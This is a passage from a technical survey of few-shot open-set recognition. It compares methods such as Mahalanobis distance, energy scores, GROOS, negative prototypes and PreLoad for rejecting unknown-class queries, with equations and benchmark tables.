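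Mehta and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortage of support examples. They compared covariance matrices from few-shot and many-shot data and found that the few-shot ones were degenerate, with almost no variance in many directions. pNML gained about 6 points from ten examples, while softmax confidence gained only 2.5 to 3, which fits this explanation. The evidence from Mahalanobis distance is weaker, because on miniImageNet it gained about as much as softmax confidence.

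Other features of the test may also have hurt Deep Mahalanobis. The original method computes a score at each block of the feature extractor and learns how to weight them. Mehta and colleagues found that the learned weights overfitted, so they used the highest score from any block instead. A query then counts as familiar if it looks familiar at just one block, and scores from blocks with different numbers of features are hard to compare. The method also ignores the classifier that the hypernetwork produces for the episode. The gap of almost 15 points on CIFAR-FS therefore can't be attributed to the covariance estimate alone.

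### A comparison on short texts

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *APP*, compared softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance on messages to chatbots. They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on 5, 10 or 20 examples of each known intent (the type of request in a message). They did not use episodes or base classes. On Banking, a dataset of questions from bank customers, they treated a random quarter of the intents as known and the rest as unknown.

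The first number in each table cell is the share of known messages that the system assigned to the right intent. The second is the share of unknown messages that it rejected.

| Score | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% / 29.2% | 59.4% / 56.1% | 69.9% / 75.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 53.5% / 56.4% | 61.5% / 62.7% | 70.4% / 74.5% |
| Energy | 53.6% / 60.2% | 60.2% / 68.8% | 68.2% / 80.9% |
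| ProtoOOD | 61.0% / 73.3% | 66.9% / 78.0% | 67.6% / 84.0% |

With five examples, Mahalanobis distance led to far fewer correct rejections than softmax confidence, and fewer correct labels. With 20, it had caught up, as one would expect if the covariance estimate was the problem. The 20-example figures for softmax confidence are doubtful because they match another method's in every column of the paper's table, but a second dataset, Stackoverflow, shows the same trend. With five examples, Mahalanobis distance rejected 24.2% of unknown messages in that dataset, and softmax confidence rejected 34.9%. With 20, the figures were 52.0% and 54.4%, and accuracy on known messages was similar.

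On Banking, energy led to more correct rejections than softmax confidence with five, ten and 20 examples. Accuracy on known messages was no lower with five examples, but it was slightly lower with ten and 20, so part of the increase in correct rejections may come from a stricter cut-off.

The paper's main measure is the F1 score for unknown messages, which is the harmonic mean of the share of rejections that are correct and the share of unknown messages that are rejected. This score is misleading here because about three-quarters of the test messages are unknown. A system that rejected every message would be useless as a classifier, but its F1 score would be about 86%, higher than the 79.8% that ProtoOOD achieves with five examples.

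ProtoOOD is the basic detector of Wang, He and colleagues. It adjusts its prototypes during training instead of computing them as averages. One loss pulls messages with the same intent together and pushes messages with different intents apart, and another pulls each message towards the prototype of its intent. The detector rejects a message if its highest cosine similarity to any prototype is below a cut-off. With five examples, it did much better than energy on both measures. However, the two methods differ in training as well as in score, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from measuring similarity to prototypes.

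The full method, adaptive prototypical pseudo-labelling (APP), also uses a large collection of unlabelled messages, some known and some unknown. It treats messages very similar to a prototype as known and those with very low similarity to every prototype as unknown. Further training pulls the presumed known messages towards the prototypes and pushes the presumed unknown ones away. With ten examples on Banking, this raised accuracy on known messages from 66.9% to 71.6% and the share of unknown messages rejected from 78.0% to 87.0%.

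Both parts of the extra training are necessary when examples are scarce. With five examples, extra training that pushed away the presumed unknown messages without the extra loss that pulls in the known ones lowered the share of unknown messages rejected from 73.3% to 54.1%. Wang, He and colleagues explain that some of the presumed unknown messages are actually known, so pushing them away also increases the distances of known messages.

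### Learning to predict the covariance

Willette and colleagues keep the Mahalanobis distance but train a second network on many episodes to predict the covariance, rather than estimating it from the support set alone. The network can learn how classes usually vary and apply this to a new class with few examples. Liu and colleagues also learn a Mahalanobis metric during training.

The method of Willette and colleagues processes a query in five steps.

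1. **Centre the support embeddings.** The method computes the prototype $c_k$ of each class and subtracts it from the class's support embeddings. With one example per class, this would leave only zeros, so the method skips the subtraction.
2. **Predict the covariance.** The second network, a set encoder, takes these embeddings as an unordered set. It outputs a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ with positive entries and a narrow matrix $\Phi_k$ with $r$ columns. The covariance is
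$$\Sigma_k = \Lambda_k + \Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$$
3. **Compute the logits.** Each class gets a mean logit based on its Mahalanobis distance $D_k$:
$$m_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}D_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k|$$
The second term is a penalty for classes with a wide covariance, which would otherwise have an advantage everywhere.
4. **Compute the energy.** The method uses the squared Mahalanobis distances to all classes:
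$$h = -\frac{1}{T}\log\sum_k e^{-D_k^2}$$
It replaces $h$ with a small positive number if the result is lower than that.
5. **Average over random logits.** The method draws each logit many times from a normal distribution with mean $m_k$ and variance $h$, applies softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities.

The diagonal part guarantees that the covariance has an inverse, since no variance can be zero. It also keeps the number of predicted values manageable. On miniImageNet, where the embedding has 1,600 dimensions, a full covariance matrix would have about 1.28 million separate entries, while the diagonal has 1,600 and each column of $\Phi_k$ adds another 1,600.

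The random logits compensate for softmax's shift invariance. Near a prototype, the energy is low and the logits hardly vary, so the randomness barely changes the prediction. Far from every prototype, the energy is high and the random variation can outweigh one class's small lead over the others, so the top class changes between draws and the average prediction becomes flatter.

The prototypes are again (0, 0) and (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction and $T = 1$. At (0, 100), the first class's logit is higher by 2, which ordinary softmax turns into a confidence of 0.88. Each logit has a variance of about 10,000, or a standard deviation of about 100. A lead of 2 is negligible by comparison, so the averaged confidence is about 0.51.

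The correction is weaker along the line through the prototypes. At (−10, 0), the first class's logit leads by 22, and each logit has a standard deviation of 10, so the averaged confidence is about 0.94. Farther out, the lead and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, and confidence levels off at about 0.92. If the classes have different covariances, the lead can grow with the square of the distance, and confidence can again tend to 1. These limits follow from the equations if $h$ is the variance of the logits, as the paper's text describes it.

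Willette and colleagues train the networks without random logits and choose $T$ afterwards. They start with $T$ at 1 and raise it until the random logits no longer increase the loss compared with fixed ones. A higher $T$ reduces the variation and keeps predictions for known queries from becoming too uncertain.

### Calibration on unknown classes

The main test used expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

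$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The table lists this error for queries from classes outside the support set. The diagonal version of the method has no $\Phi_k$, and in the rank-1 version $\Phi_k$ has one column.

| Test | Prototypical network | Diagonal version | Rank-1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 68.5% | 34.0% | 33.2% |
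| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 67.6% | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 77.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 72.1% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 33.2% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 47.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |

The method reduced the error in every test, and the diagonal version reduced it by 30% to 50%. The prototypical network's temperature had already been tuned after training, so this improvement goes beyond what a better fixed temperature achieved. Adding the column made little difference.

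Unknown queries have no correct label in the episode, so their accuracy needs an interpretation. In a two-class test with random points as the unknown queries, the prototypical network had an error of 48.2%. This suggests that the calculation counted about half of the predictions as correct by chance and that average confidence was about 98%. If the same applies to miniImageNet, where chance accuracy is 20%, average confidence on unknown queries in 5-shot episodes fell from about 67% to 52%, still far above the 20% of a completely flat prediction.

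The improvement came with worse performance on known classes. On miniImageNet, the diagonal version's calibration error on known queries rose from 5.6% to 9.4% in 1-shot episodes and from 4.1% to 8.3% in 5-shot episodes. Accuracy fell slightly, from 48.6% to 48.3% in 1-shot episodes and from 67.6% to 66.1% in 5-shot episodes.

The method was also better calibrated on distorted images of known classes. Willette and colleagues applied 17 kinds of corruption to the miniImageNet queries at up to five intensities and left the support images clean. In 5-shot episodes, the average calibration error fell from 27.8% to 15.6%, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

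Although the learned covariance improved calibration, it made almost no difference when Willette and colleagues used energy to separate known from unknown queries on miniImageNet. The prototypical network's area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was 0.609 in 1-shot episodes and 0.596 in 5-shot episodes, compared with 0.607 and 0.602 for the diagonal version. The flatter probabilities might still help a user who needs a fixed cut-off on softmax confidence.

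The same tests included ProtoDDU, a version of the prototypical network that estimates covariance from the support set. On three simple two-dimensional tasks, ranking by energy gave it AUROCs of 7% to 18%, compared with 93% to 95% for the ordinary prototypical network. Scores so far below 50% mean that the ranking was largely reversed. Noise alone in the covariance would push the AUROC towards 50%, so there may be another cause, possibly the sign of the score. On miniImageNet, which consists of photographs, the area under ProtoDDU's precision-recall curve was 0.473 in 1-shot episodes and 0.479 in 5-shot episodes, well below the ordinary network's.

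### Training the energy directly

Energy normally comes from the logits of a network trained for classification. In *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead train the energy itself to be low for known queries and high for unknown ones. The method is called "glocal" because it adds a global energy and a local one.

The global energy uses the distances between the query's embedding and the prototypes, after an attention layer adjusts the prototypes relative to each other. The local energy uses the feature map, the grid of features the network computes before averaging them into a single embedding. On miniImageNet the grid has about 25 positions, each covering part of the image.

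For each position in the query's grid, the method finds the $k$ most similar positions in the average grid of a class, using cosine similarity. It averages these $k$ similarities and adds up the results over all positions, which gives the local similarity $s_k^{\text{local}}$ between the query and class $k$. The total energy is

$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{-d_k} - \log\sum_k e^{s_k^{\text{local}}}$$

The local part is meant for unknown queries whose embeddings are similar to those of a known class. Two animals may differ only in one part of the body, or two different objects may share a large background. Comparing individual positions can reveal differences that are hidden when the whole image is averaged.

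Wang, Pang and colleagues add an energy-based loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual classification loss. In each training episode, queries from other base classes serve as unknown queries. The added loss penalizes known queries with energy above −1 and unknown queries with energy below 1. Because these limits are the same in every episode, training also pushes energies towards a common scale. This could make a fixed cut-off more reliable on new tasks, but AUROC does not measure that reliability.

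On miniImageNet, the method had an AUROC of 73.7% in 5-way 1-shot episodes and 82.3% in 5-way 5-shot episodes. The highest AUROCs among the earlier methods compared were 72.4% and 80.3%. The method's accuracy, 68.3% in 1-shot episodes and 83.1% in 5-shot episodes, was about the same as that of the best earlier methods.

The improvement over a prototypical network looks much larger, because that baseline's AUROC was only 51.8% in 1-shot episodes and 60.4% in 5-shot episodes. But Boudiaf and colleagues obtained 65.0% and 70.6% on the same dataset using softmax confidence with SimpleShot, which also assigns queries to the nearest prototype. The two tests used different networks and episodes, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weak baseline exaggerates the improvement. The system also differs from a prototypical network in its prototypes, its local features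 and its training on unknown queries, so energy accounts for only part of the improvement.

*Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (Ren, Luo and Huang, 2025) presents a method for sorting unknown images into new categories. A biologist could use it to group photographs of undescribed plants, whereas an energy score would only flag them as unknown. The method needs unlabelled images for training and assumes that the user knows the total number of categories.

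## Adding a "none of the above" option

Softmax over five classes always divides 100% of the probability among them, however far the query is from all five. A sixth option for unknown queries can take some or all of that probability. Whether it makes the classifier sensitive to distance depends on how the sixth logit changes as the query moves away from the five classes.

### A constant distance for the extra class

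The simplest version is Background Detection, which Kvinge and colleagues built as a benchmark for their main method. It treats the extra class as if it were at the same distance $M$ from every query. The probability that a query is unknown is then

$$p(\text{none} \mid x) = \frac{e^{-M}}{e^{-M} + \sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

Once every prototype's squared distance exceeds $M$, the extra class has the highest probability. In the dalmatian example, with squared distances of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, an extra class with $M = 4$ gets about 4%. If all five squared distances were larger by 1,000, it would get practically 100%. Softmax is still shift-invariant, but the increase now shifts only five of the six logits.

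The formula is closely related to energy. Since $\sum_k e^{-d_k} = e^{-E}$, it simplifies to

$$p(\text{none} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{M - E}}$$

This probability rises whenever the energy rises, so Background Detection ranks queries in the same order as energy does. Once the network is trained, changing $M$ would not change the AUROC. $M$ matters during training, when the network can learn to place known queries within $M$ of their prototypes and unknown ones beyond it. However, $M$ is a single cut-off for both tight and loose classes.

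### A fixed point in the embedding space

Kvinge and colleagues' main method is GROOS (Generic Representation Out-Of-Support detection). It replaces the constant $M$ with the query's distance to a fixed point $g$, the generic representation, which represents the data as a whole rather than any one class. The origin works well as $g$ in practice. The classifier measures the plain Euclidean distance from the query to each prototype and to $g$, then applies softmax to the negative distances.

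The paper contradicts itself on how to use the extra class's probability. In the text, a query is accepted when this probability is above the cut-off, but in the pseudocode it is rejected. The pseudocode must be right, because a high probability means that the query is close to $g$.

GROOS places strict demands on the embedding, since the same class can be known in one episode and unknown in the next. When the support set includes Labradors, a Labrador query has to be closer to the Labrador prototype than to $g$. When it doesn't, the query has to be closer to $g$ than to the pug prototype or any other. The network gives the photograph the same embedding $z$ both times, so for a query of class $k$ both conditions must hold at once:

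$$\|z - c_k\| < \|z - g\| < \|z - c_j\| \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

Some arrangements make this impossible. In an example from the paper's appendix, $g$ is at (1, 0), the first prototype at (0, 0) and the second at (−1, 0). A query of the second class would need a horizontal coordinate below 0 to be closer to its own prototype than to $g$, and above ½ to be closer to $g$ than to the first prototype.

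The arrangement works if $g$ is at the origin and four prototypes surround it at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Queries of the first class can then lie anywhere to the right of $x = ½$, as long as $y$ is between −½ and ½. Training seems to produce this kind of solution. In two-dimensional plots, the classes spread out around $g$ like spokes, whereas Background Detection only made the clusters tighter.

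In a high-dimensional embedding space, many prototypes can lie at distance $a$ from $g$ in mutually perpendicular directions. Each is then $1.41a$ from every other prototype, which satisfies the inequality with some margin. But a network can learn this arrangement only for the classes it trains on, and classes from unfamiliar data may all land on one side of $g$. Centered GROOS therefore moves $g$ to the mean of all support and query embeddings in the episode. This requires a batch of queries, and the position of $g$ then depends on how many of them are unknown.

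### The GROOS benchmark

Kvinge and colleagues compared their three detectors with MinDist, which uses the distance to the nearest prototype, and LCBO, a small network that scores each query-prototype pair. They tested on 1,000 episodes, each 5-way 5-shot with 40 known and 40 unknown queries. In the first test, the training and test classes came from the same dataset. CUB-200 consists of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the AUROCs.

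| Detector | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOS | 90.2% | 90.6% | 99.5% |
| MinDist | 88.6% | 89.2% | 99.5% |
| Centered GROOS | 88.4% | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Background Detection | 86.9% | 88.0% | 98.9% |
| LCBO | 84.7% | 87.6% | 99.3% |

GROOS beat MinDist by about 1.5 points on the two photographic datasets. Background Detection was worse than MinDist on all three datasets, so adding a softmax entry does not by itself improve detection. Softmax confidence was not tested, so the results don't show a gain over it.

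These scores are also high for a few-shot test. The feature extractor, a ResNet-18, started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of animals and objects as CIFAR-100, so it had probably already been trained on some of the novel classes. With a small four-layer network instead, LCBO had the highest AUROC on CUB-200, at 72.0%, while GROOS and MinDist both scored just under 67%.

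In the second test, the networks trained on one set of ImageNet classes and then processed episodes from other datasets.

| Detector | ImageNet, new classes | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | Aircraft | Textures | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOS | 95.7% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Centered GROOS | 95.0% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 61.8% | 82.3% | 96.2% |
| MinDist | 95.0% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 59.4% | 72.7% | 95.3% |
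| Background Detection | 93.6% | 77.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 71.8% | 89.8% |
| LCBO | 92.6% | 76.3% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 65.3% | 89.0% |

GROOS, which uses a point fixed in advance, was still ahead on new ImageNet classes but fell behind MinDist on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. Centered GROOS had the highest AUROC on four of the five, although its lead over MinDist was within the margin of error on CIFAR-100 and Aircraft. The lead was large only on Textures, at almost 10 points. MinDist, which has no extra class and so no point to place, did best on Omniglot, whose handwritten characters look least like ImageNet photographs.

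### Negative prototypes generated for each task

A second network can compute a separate point for each task from its support set, instead of using the same point for every task. This point is called a negative prototype. In *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, the network computes it in three steps.

1. An attention layer adjusts each of the five prototypes using related classes. In the version called ATT, these are the other prototypes of the episode. In ATT-G, they are the base classes.
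2. The network averages the five adjusted prototypes.
3. A small neural network turns the average into the negative prototype. Using five such networks produces five negative prototypes.

The classifier rejects a query if its cosine similarity to any negative prototype exceeds its similarity to every class. Training uses pairs of tasks in which the known classes of one are the unknown classes of the other, so every class appears as both known and unknown, much as the GROOS inequality requires. On miniImageNet, pairing the tasks raised the 1-shot AUROC only from 71.8% to 72.4%.

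The main advantage of the negative prototype is that it sets a cut-off for each query, so nobody has to choose one. The paper tested this with an F1 score averaged over the five known classes and the unknown class. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, ATT-G scored 48.2%, while a comparable classifier with a fixed cut-off scored 45.3% at the best of four settings and 31.0% at the worst. Using the plain mean of the five prototypes as the negative prototype gave 45.6%, so most of the benefit doesn't require an elaborate generator.

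*Dummy Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Open-Set Keyword Spotting* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Its generator passes each prototype through a small network, takes the largest value in each coordinate across the classes, and converts the result into one or more "dummy" prototypes, three by default. With five recordings per keyword, an ordinary prototypical network had an AUROC of 68.4%, while the full method had 86.7% with three dummies and 85.9% with one.

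Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Unknowns from Unknowns* that a negative prototype made from the support set stays too close to the known classes. For example, one generated from images of dalmatians may resemble another dog, even though an unknown image could just as well show a guitar. Their method, DNPG, first learns one point for each base class, far from that class's images and close to those of the other base classes. For a new class, it mixes the points of similar base classes. Small networks then turn the mixtures into several negative prototypes for the task.

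A classifier with several negative prototypes can end up using only a few of them. When Zhang and colleagues generated up to eight, at most three were ever the closest to a test query. They fixed this by pulling each negative prototype towards a class of the paired task during training, after which all of them were used. Performance peaked at five negative prototypes. Forcing the queries to spread evenly over the prototypes made detection worse, probably because the unknown classes in an episode are sometimes similar.

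The table compares AUROCs on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. All the methods use a ResNet-12, but the results come from different papers.

| Method | Extra class | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, as run by Kim and colleagues | No | 55.3% | 61.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' open-set training | No | 60.6% | 67.4% |
| Dummy prototypes | Yes | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| One small network applied to the mean prototype, as run by Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 71.3% | 79.0% |
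| ATT-G | Yes | 72.4% | 79.9% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues' trained energy | No | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| DNPG | Yes | 74.2% | 83.6% |

All the methods below the first row train on unknown queries. Liu and colleagues' method then scores queries by softmax confidence over the known classes, and its AUROC is about 10 points below that of any method with an extra class. Training on unknown queries therefore can't explain the whole gain. But an extra class isn't necessary, since the trained energy has none and does almost as well as DNPG. On the larger tieredImageNet, ATT-G performed about as well as SnaTCHer, an earlier method that has no negative prototype.

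Zhang and colleagues also report that the similarity between unknown queries and their closest negative prototype averaged over 0.7 with DNPG and about 0.55 with ATT-G. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC, because known queries may have become more similar to the negative prototypes too.

Ren and colleagues sort few-shot open-set recognition methods into three families, one of which uses negative prototypes. Some object detectors use similar prototypes. *FSP-DETR* (2025), a system for finding parasite eggs in microscope images, forms a "none-of-the-above" prototype by averaging the features of image regions that contain no labelled egg. *Learning Multi-Modal Prototypes for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) creates negative prototypes from boxes shifted slightly off each object. Both methods use these prototypes mainly to model background, which is easier to sample than unknown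 classes because every image contains some.

### Queries far from every prototype

With a constant distance $M$, the classifier is guaranteed to reject a query whose embedding is far enough away. Replacing the constant with a point removes this guarantee.

With squared distance, $\|z - g\|^2$ contains the same $z\cdot z$ term as the distances to the prototypes, so the term cancels as before. The extra class becomes one more class in a linear classifier, with score $2z\cdot g - g\cdot g$. If $g$ is at the origin, this score is always zero. When $z$ is far from the origin in direction $u$, the extra class then has the highest probability only if $u\cdot c_k$ is negative for all five prototypes. If the prototypes lie in perpendicular directions, this is true for one random direction in 32. In the other directions, the probability of a known class approaches 1 as $z$ moves farther away.

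If $g$ is the mean of the prototypes, it never has the highest score far from them, since an average of five numbers can't exceed the largest. Centered GROOS is close to this case when few of the queries are unknown.

GROOS uses plain distance, which bounds the differences between logits but does not restore the guarantee. The triangle inequality implies that the probability of the extra class is highest at $g$, so GROOS works only if the network maps unknown queries towards $g$.

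The next table shows the probability of the extra class for prototypes at (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5), with $g$ at the origin. In the last column, the extra class has a temperature of 3 and the known classes have a temperature of 1.

| Query | Constant, $M = 3$, plain distance | Point, plain distance | Point, squared distance | Point, squared distance, temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
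| At $g$ | 65% | 97% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| On the prototype (5, 0) | 5% | 0.7% | practically 0% | 0.02% |
| At (100, 0) | practically 100% | 0.7% | practically 0% | practically 100% |
| 100 from (5, 0), at right angles to the plane | practically 100% | 22% | practically 0% | practically 100% |

Kim and colleagues use the higher temperature for their dummy prototypes. They chose it to make the loss on the dummy easier to reduce, but it also prevents the $z\cdot z$ terms from cancelling. Dividing only the dummy's squared distance by 3 leaves a difference of two-thirds of $z\cdot z$ in the dummy's favour. As $z$ gets longer, this difference eventually exceeds any term that grows in proportion to the length of $z$.

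A known class is then more probable than the dummy only where its squared distance is less than a third of the dummy's. That region is a ball with a radius of 0.87 times the distance between the two points, whereas with equal temperatures it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On spoken commands, raising the dummy's temperature from 1 to 3 improved the 5-shot AUROC from 82.2% to 86.7%, and raising it to 10 gave no further improvement. It is unclear from the tests whether the closed boundary or the easier training caused the gain.

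ATT-G and DNPG use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of $z$, so moving a distant query farther out does not change its confidence.

### PreLoad

Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class that provably becomes the most probable one far from the training data. Their method, PreLoad, was built for ordinary classifiers with a linear output layer, where the logit of each class grows at most in proportion to the length of the embedding. The logit of the extra class uses the squares of the embedding's coordinates:

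$$s_{\text{none}} = \sum_i w_i z_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

All the weights are positive, so the sum grows with the square of the length in every direction. Their first theorem is that, with this extra class, no network's confidence in a known class can tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. They also prove a stronger theorem for ReLU networks, that the probability of the extra class tends to 1 for almost every input. This theorem assumes that no two coordinates of the embedding respond identically to the input within a linear region, which ensures that the embedding keeps growing.

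Background Detection would have the same form as PreLoad if it used squared distances. Adding $z\cdot z$ to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but makes the class logits linear in $z$. The constant logit $-M$ becomes $z\cdot z - M$, which is the PreLoad formula with every weight equal to 1 and $b = -M$. A prototypical network can therefore get this protection by adding one constant logit.

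The theorems describe a limit and don't give the distance at which it takes effect. For instance, if a class logit is twice the length of the embedding and the extra logit is 0.01 times the squared length minus 5, the known class stays ahead until the length exceeds about 202. Rashid and colleagues train the weights on 300,000 random images as examples of unknown inputs, so that the extra class also responds closer to the data.

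They compared PreLoad with an ordinary trained "none" class, whose logit is linear, and with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on the same random images. The far inputs were random images scaled up by a factor of 10,000 or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table gives the share of unknown inputs that each CIFAR-10 classifier accepted with its cut-off set to accept 95% of known ones.

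| Method | Scaled up | Moved in a random direction | Average of six ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax confidence | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Linear "none" class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

The results for the linear class are averages of five runs, with standard errors of 20 and 24.5 points. These errors would arise if one run in the first test and two in the second accepted every far input and the other runs accepted none. This all-or-nothing pattern follows from the linear argument, since the outcome for far inputs depends only on which class has the largest slope.

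PreLoad was no better than the linear class on the ordinary test sets, which contained other image collections and two kinds of noise with normal pixel values. The same was true on CIFAR-100, where the two methods accepted 25.9% and 27.5%. The guarantee doesn't worsen results there, but it doesn't help with images that fall near the known classes, which are the usual difficulty in few-shot tests.

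PreLoad trains on full datasets with a fixed list of classes and was not made for few-shot use. A user with five examples per class couldn't fit its hundreds of extra weights. But the extra logit depends only on the query's embedding, so one could learn it on the base classes and keep it while the prototypes change from task to task. Rashid and colleagues did not test this.

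## Training on classes left out of the episode

Outlier exposure and PreLoad both train on a separate collection of random images. A few-shot classifier doesn't need one, because each training episode uses only some of the base classes. With 64 base classes, a 5-way episode leaves out 59, and images of those 59 can serve as unknown queries. They are near out-of-distribution because they come from the same dataset as the known queries, and we know from their labels that they belong to none of the episode's five classes.

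A class that is known in one episode may be unknown in another. Liu and colleagues train on 30,000 episodes from miniImageNet, each with five known and five unknown classes, so each base class is known in about 2,300 episodes and unknown in about 2,300 others. The network can't lower its loss by memorizing which classes to reject, so it has to compare each query with the support set.

### A training step with known and unknown queries

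One training step for a prototypical network works as follows.

1. **Choose the classes.** Draw five known classes and some unknown ones from the base classes.
2. **Choose the images.** Draw the support set from the known classes and the queries from both groups.
3. **Classify.** Compute the five prototypes, then the softmax probabilities of every query.
4. **Compute the loss.** Average one loss over the known queries and another over the unknown ones, then add them:
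$$L = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{known}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q_{\text{known}}} -\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q_{\text{unknown}}|}\sum_{x\in Q_{\text{unknown}}} L_{\text{out}}(x)$$
5. **Update.** Adjust the feature extractor by gradient descent.

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is lowest when an unknown query has the same probability for all five classes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. There are two common choices for $L_{\text{out}}$. Mehta and colleagues adapt outlier exposure to episodes by giving each unknown query a target of $1/N$ for each of the $N$ classes:

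$$L_{\text{uniform}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log p(k \mid x)$$

Liu and colleagues instead use the negative entropy of the probabilities:

$$L_{\text{entropy}}(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\log p(k \mid x)$$

Both losses are smallest when all class probabilities are equal, but their gradients differ greatly for confident mistakes. The derivative with respect to the largest logit measures how strongly each loss pushes that logit down. If $p$ is the largest probability and $H$ the entropy, this derivative is $p - 1/N$ for the uniform target and $p(\log p + H)$ for negative entropy. The table gives both for five classes, with the remaining probability split equally among the other four.

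| Confidence on an unknown query | Derivative, uniform target | Derivative, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The worst case for a detector is a network that is almost certain which class an unknown query belongs to. Negative entropy hardly corrects the network in this case, whereas the uniform target gives its strongest correction. Neither paper compares the two losses on the same network, so it is unclear how much this difference matters in practice.

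Both losses are also shift-invariant, since they depend only on the softmax probabilities. An unknown query with the squared distances of the dalmatian example (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) has a uniform-target loss of 2.99, and the loss would be the same if every distance were larger by 1,000. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.61 when all five distances are equal, whether they are 2 or 1,000. Training with these losses makes unknown queries ambiguous between the known classes, but doesn't require them to be far from any class. This suits a detector that uses softmax confidence.

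### Entropy and a learned metric

PEELER (a contraction of "open-set meta-learning"), by Liu and colleagues, combines negative entropy with a learned Mahalanobis distance. The round, equal clusters implied by Euclidean distance may be enough to separate known classes, but unknown queries can land anywhere around a cluster, so the shape of its outer boundary also matters.

PEELER uses a second network, $g$, to predict this shape. The network outputs one number per dimension for each support image, and the average over a class's images gives the diagonal of its inverse covariance matrix:

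$$A_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} g(x_i), \qquad d_k = (z - c_k)^\top A_k\,(z - c_k)$$

The prediction works even with one example per class, when there is no variation within the support set to measure. The table shows how each part affected accuracy and AUROC on miniImageNet with a ResNet-18. The detector rejects queries with low softmax confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 example | AUROC, 1 example | Accuracy, 5 examples | AUROC, 5 examples |
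|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 56.3% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
| With the learned metric | 57.9% | 58.7% | 75.3% | 66.5% |
| With unknown queries | 56.3% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 67.9% |
| With both (PEELER) | 58.3% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% |

The learned metric alone made no clear difference to detection. Unknown queries alone added about 2 points of AUROC, and both together added 2.7 points with one example and 3.9 with five. A likely reason is that without unknown queries, the metric has to learn only the boundaries between known classes. (The lower AUROCs for this method in the comparison of negative prototypes come from a ResNet-12.)

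The number of unknown classes in each training episode seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues varied it from one to ten while keeping the number of unknown queries fixed, and this changed the AUROC much less than adding unknown classes to training had raised it. They suggest that thousands of random episodes give the network enough variety even when each episode includes few unknown classes.

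The number of known classes had a larger effect. In 10-way 1-shot episodes, the plain prototypical network had an AUROC of 71.3%, 12 points higher than in 5-way episodes, and PEELER reached 75.0%. This is surprising, because with more prototypes, an unknown query is more likely to fall near one. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks with more varied classes are more robust to unknown queries. But both training and test episodes changed from 5-way to 10-way, so the gain could come from training on harder tasks.

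The method also works with plentiful data, although the gain from unknown queries is smaller. When the known classes were the 64 miniImageNet training classes, with hundreds of images each, adding the entropy loss to the learned metric raised the AUROC from 81.1% to 82.1%.

### Similarity margins for text

Tan and colleagues used the same idea for short texts a year earlier, with a loss that depends on absolute similarity. Their method, O-Proto, trains a prototypical network on many small text classification tasks. Each training step takes a known text from one task and an unknown text from another.

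O-Proto measures the cosine similarity between a text and each prototype, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call it $F_k(x)$. Besides the usual classification loss, training uses two margins:

$$L_{\text{unknown}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_k F_k(x_{\text{unknown}}) - 0.4\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{known}} = \max\bigl(0,\ 0.8 - F_y(x_{\text{known}})\bigr)$$

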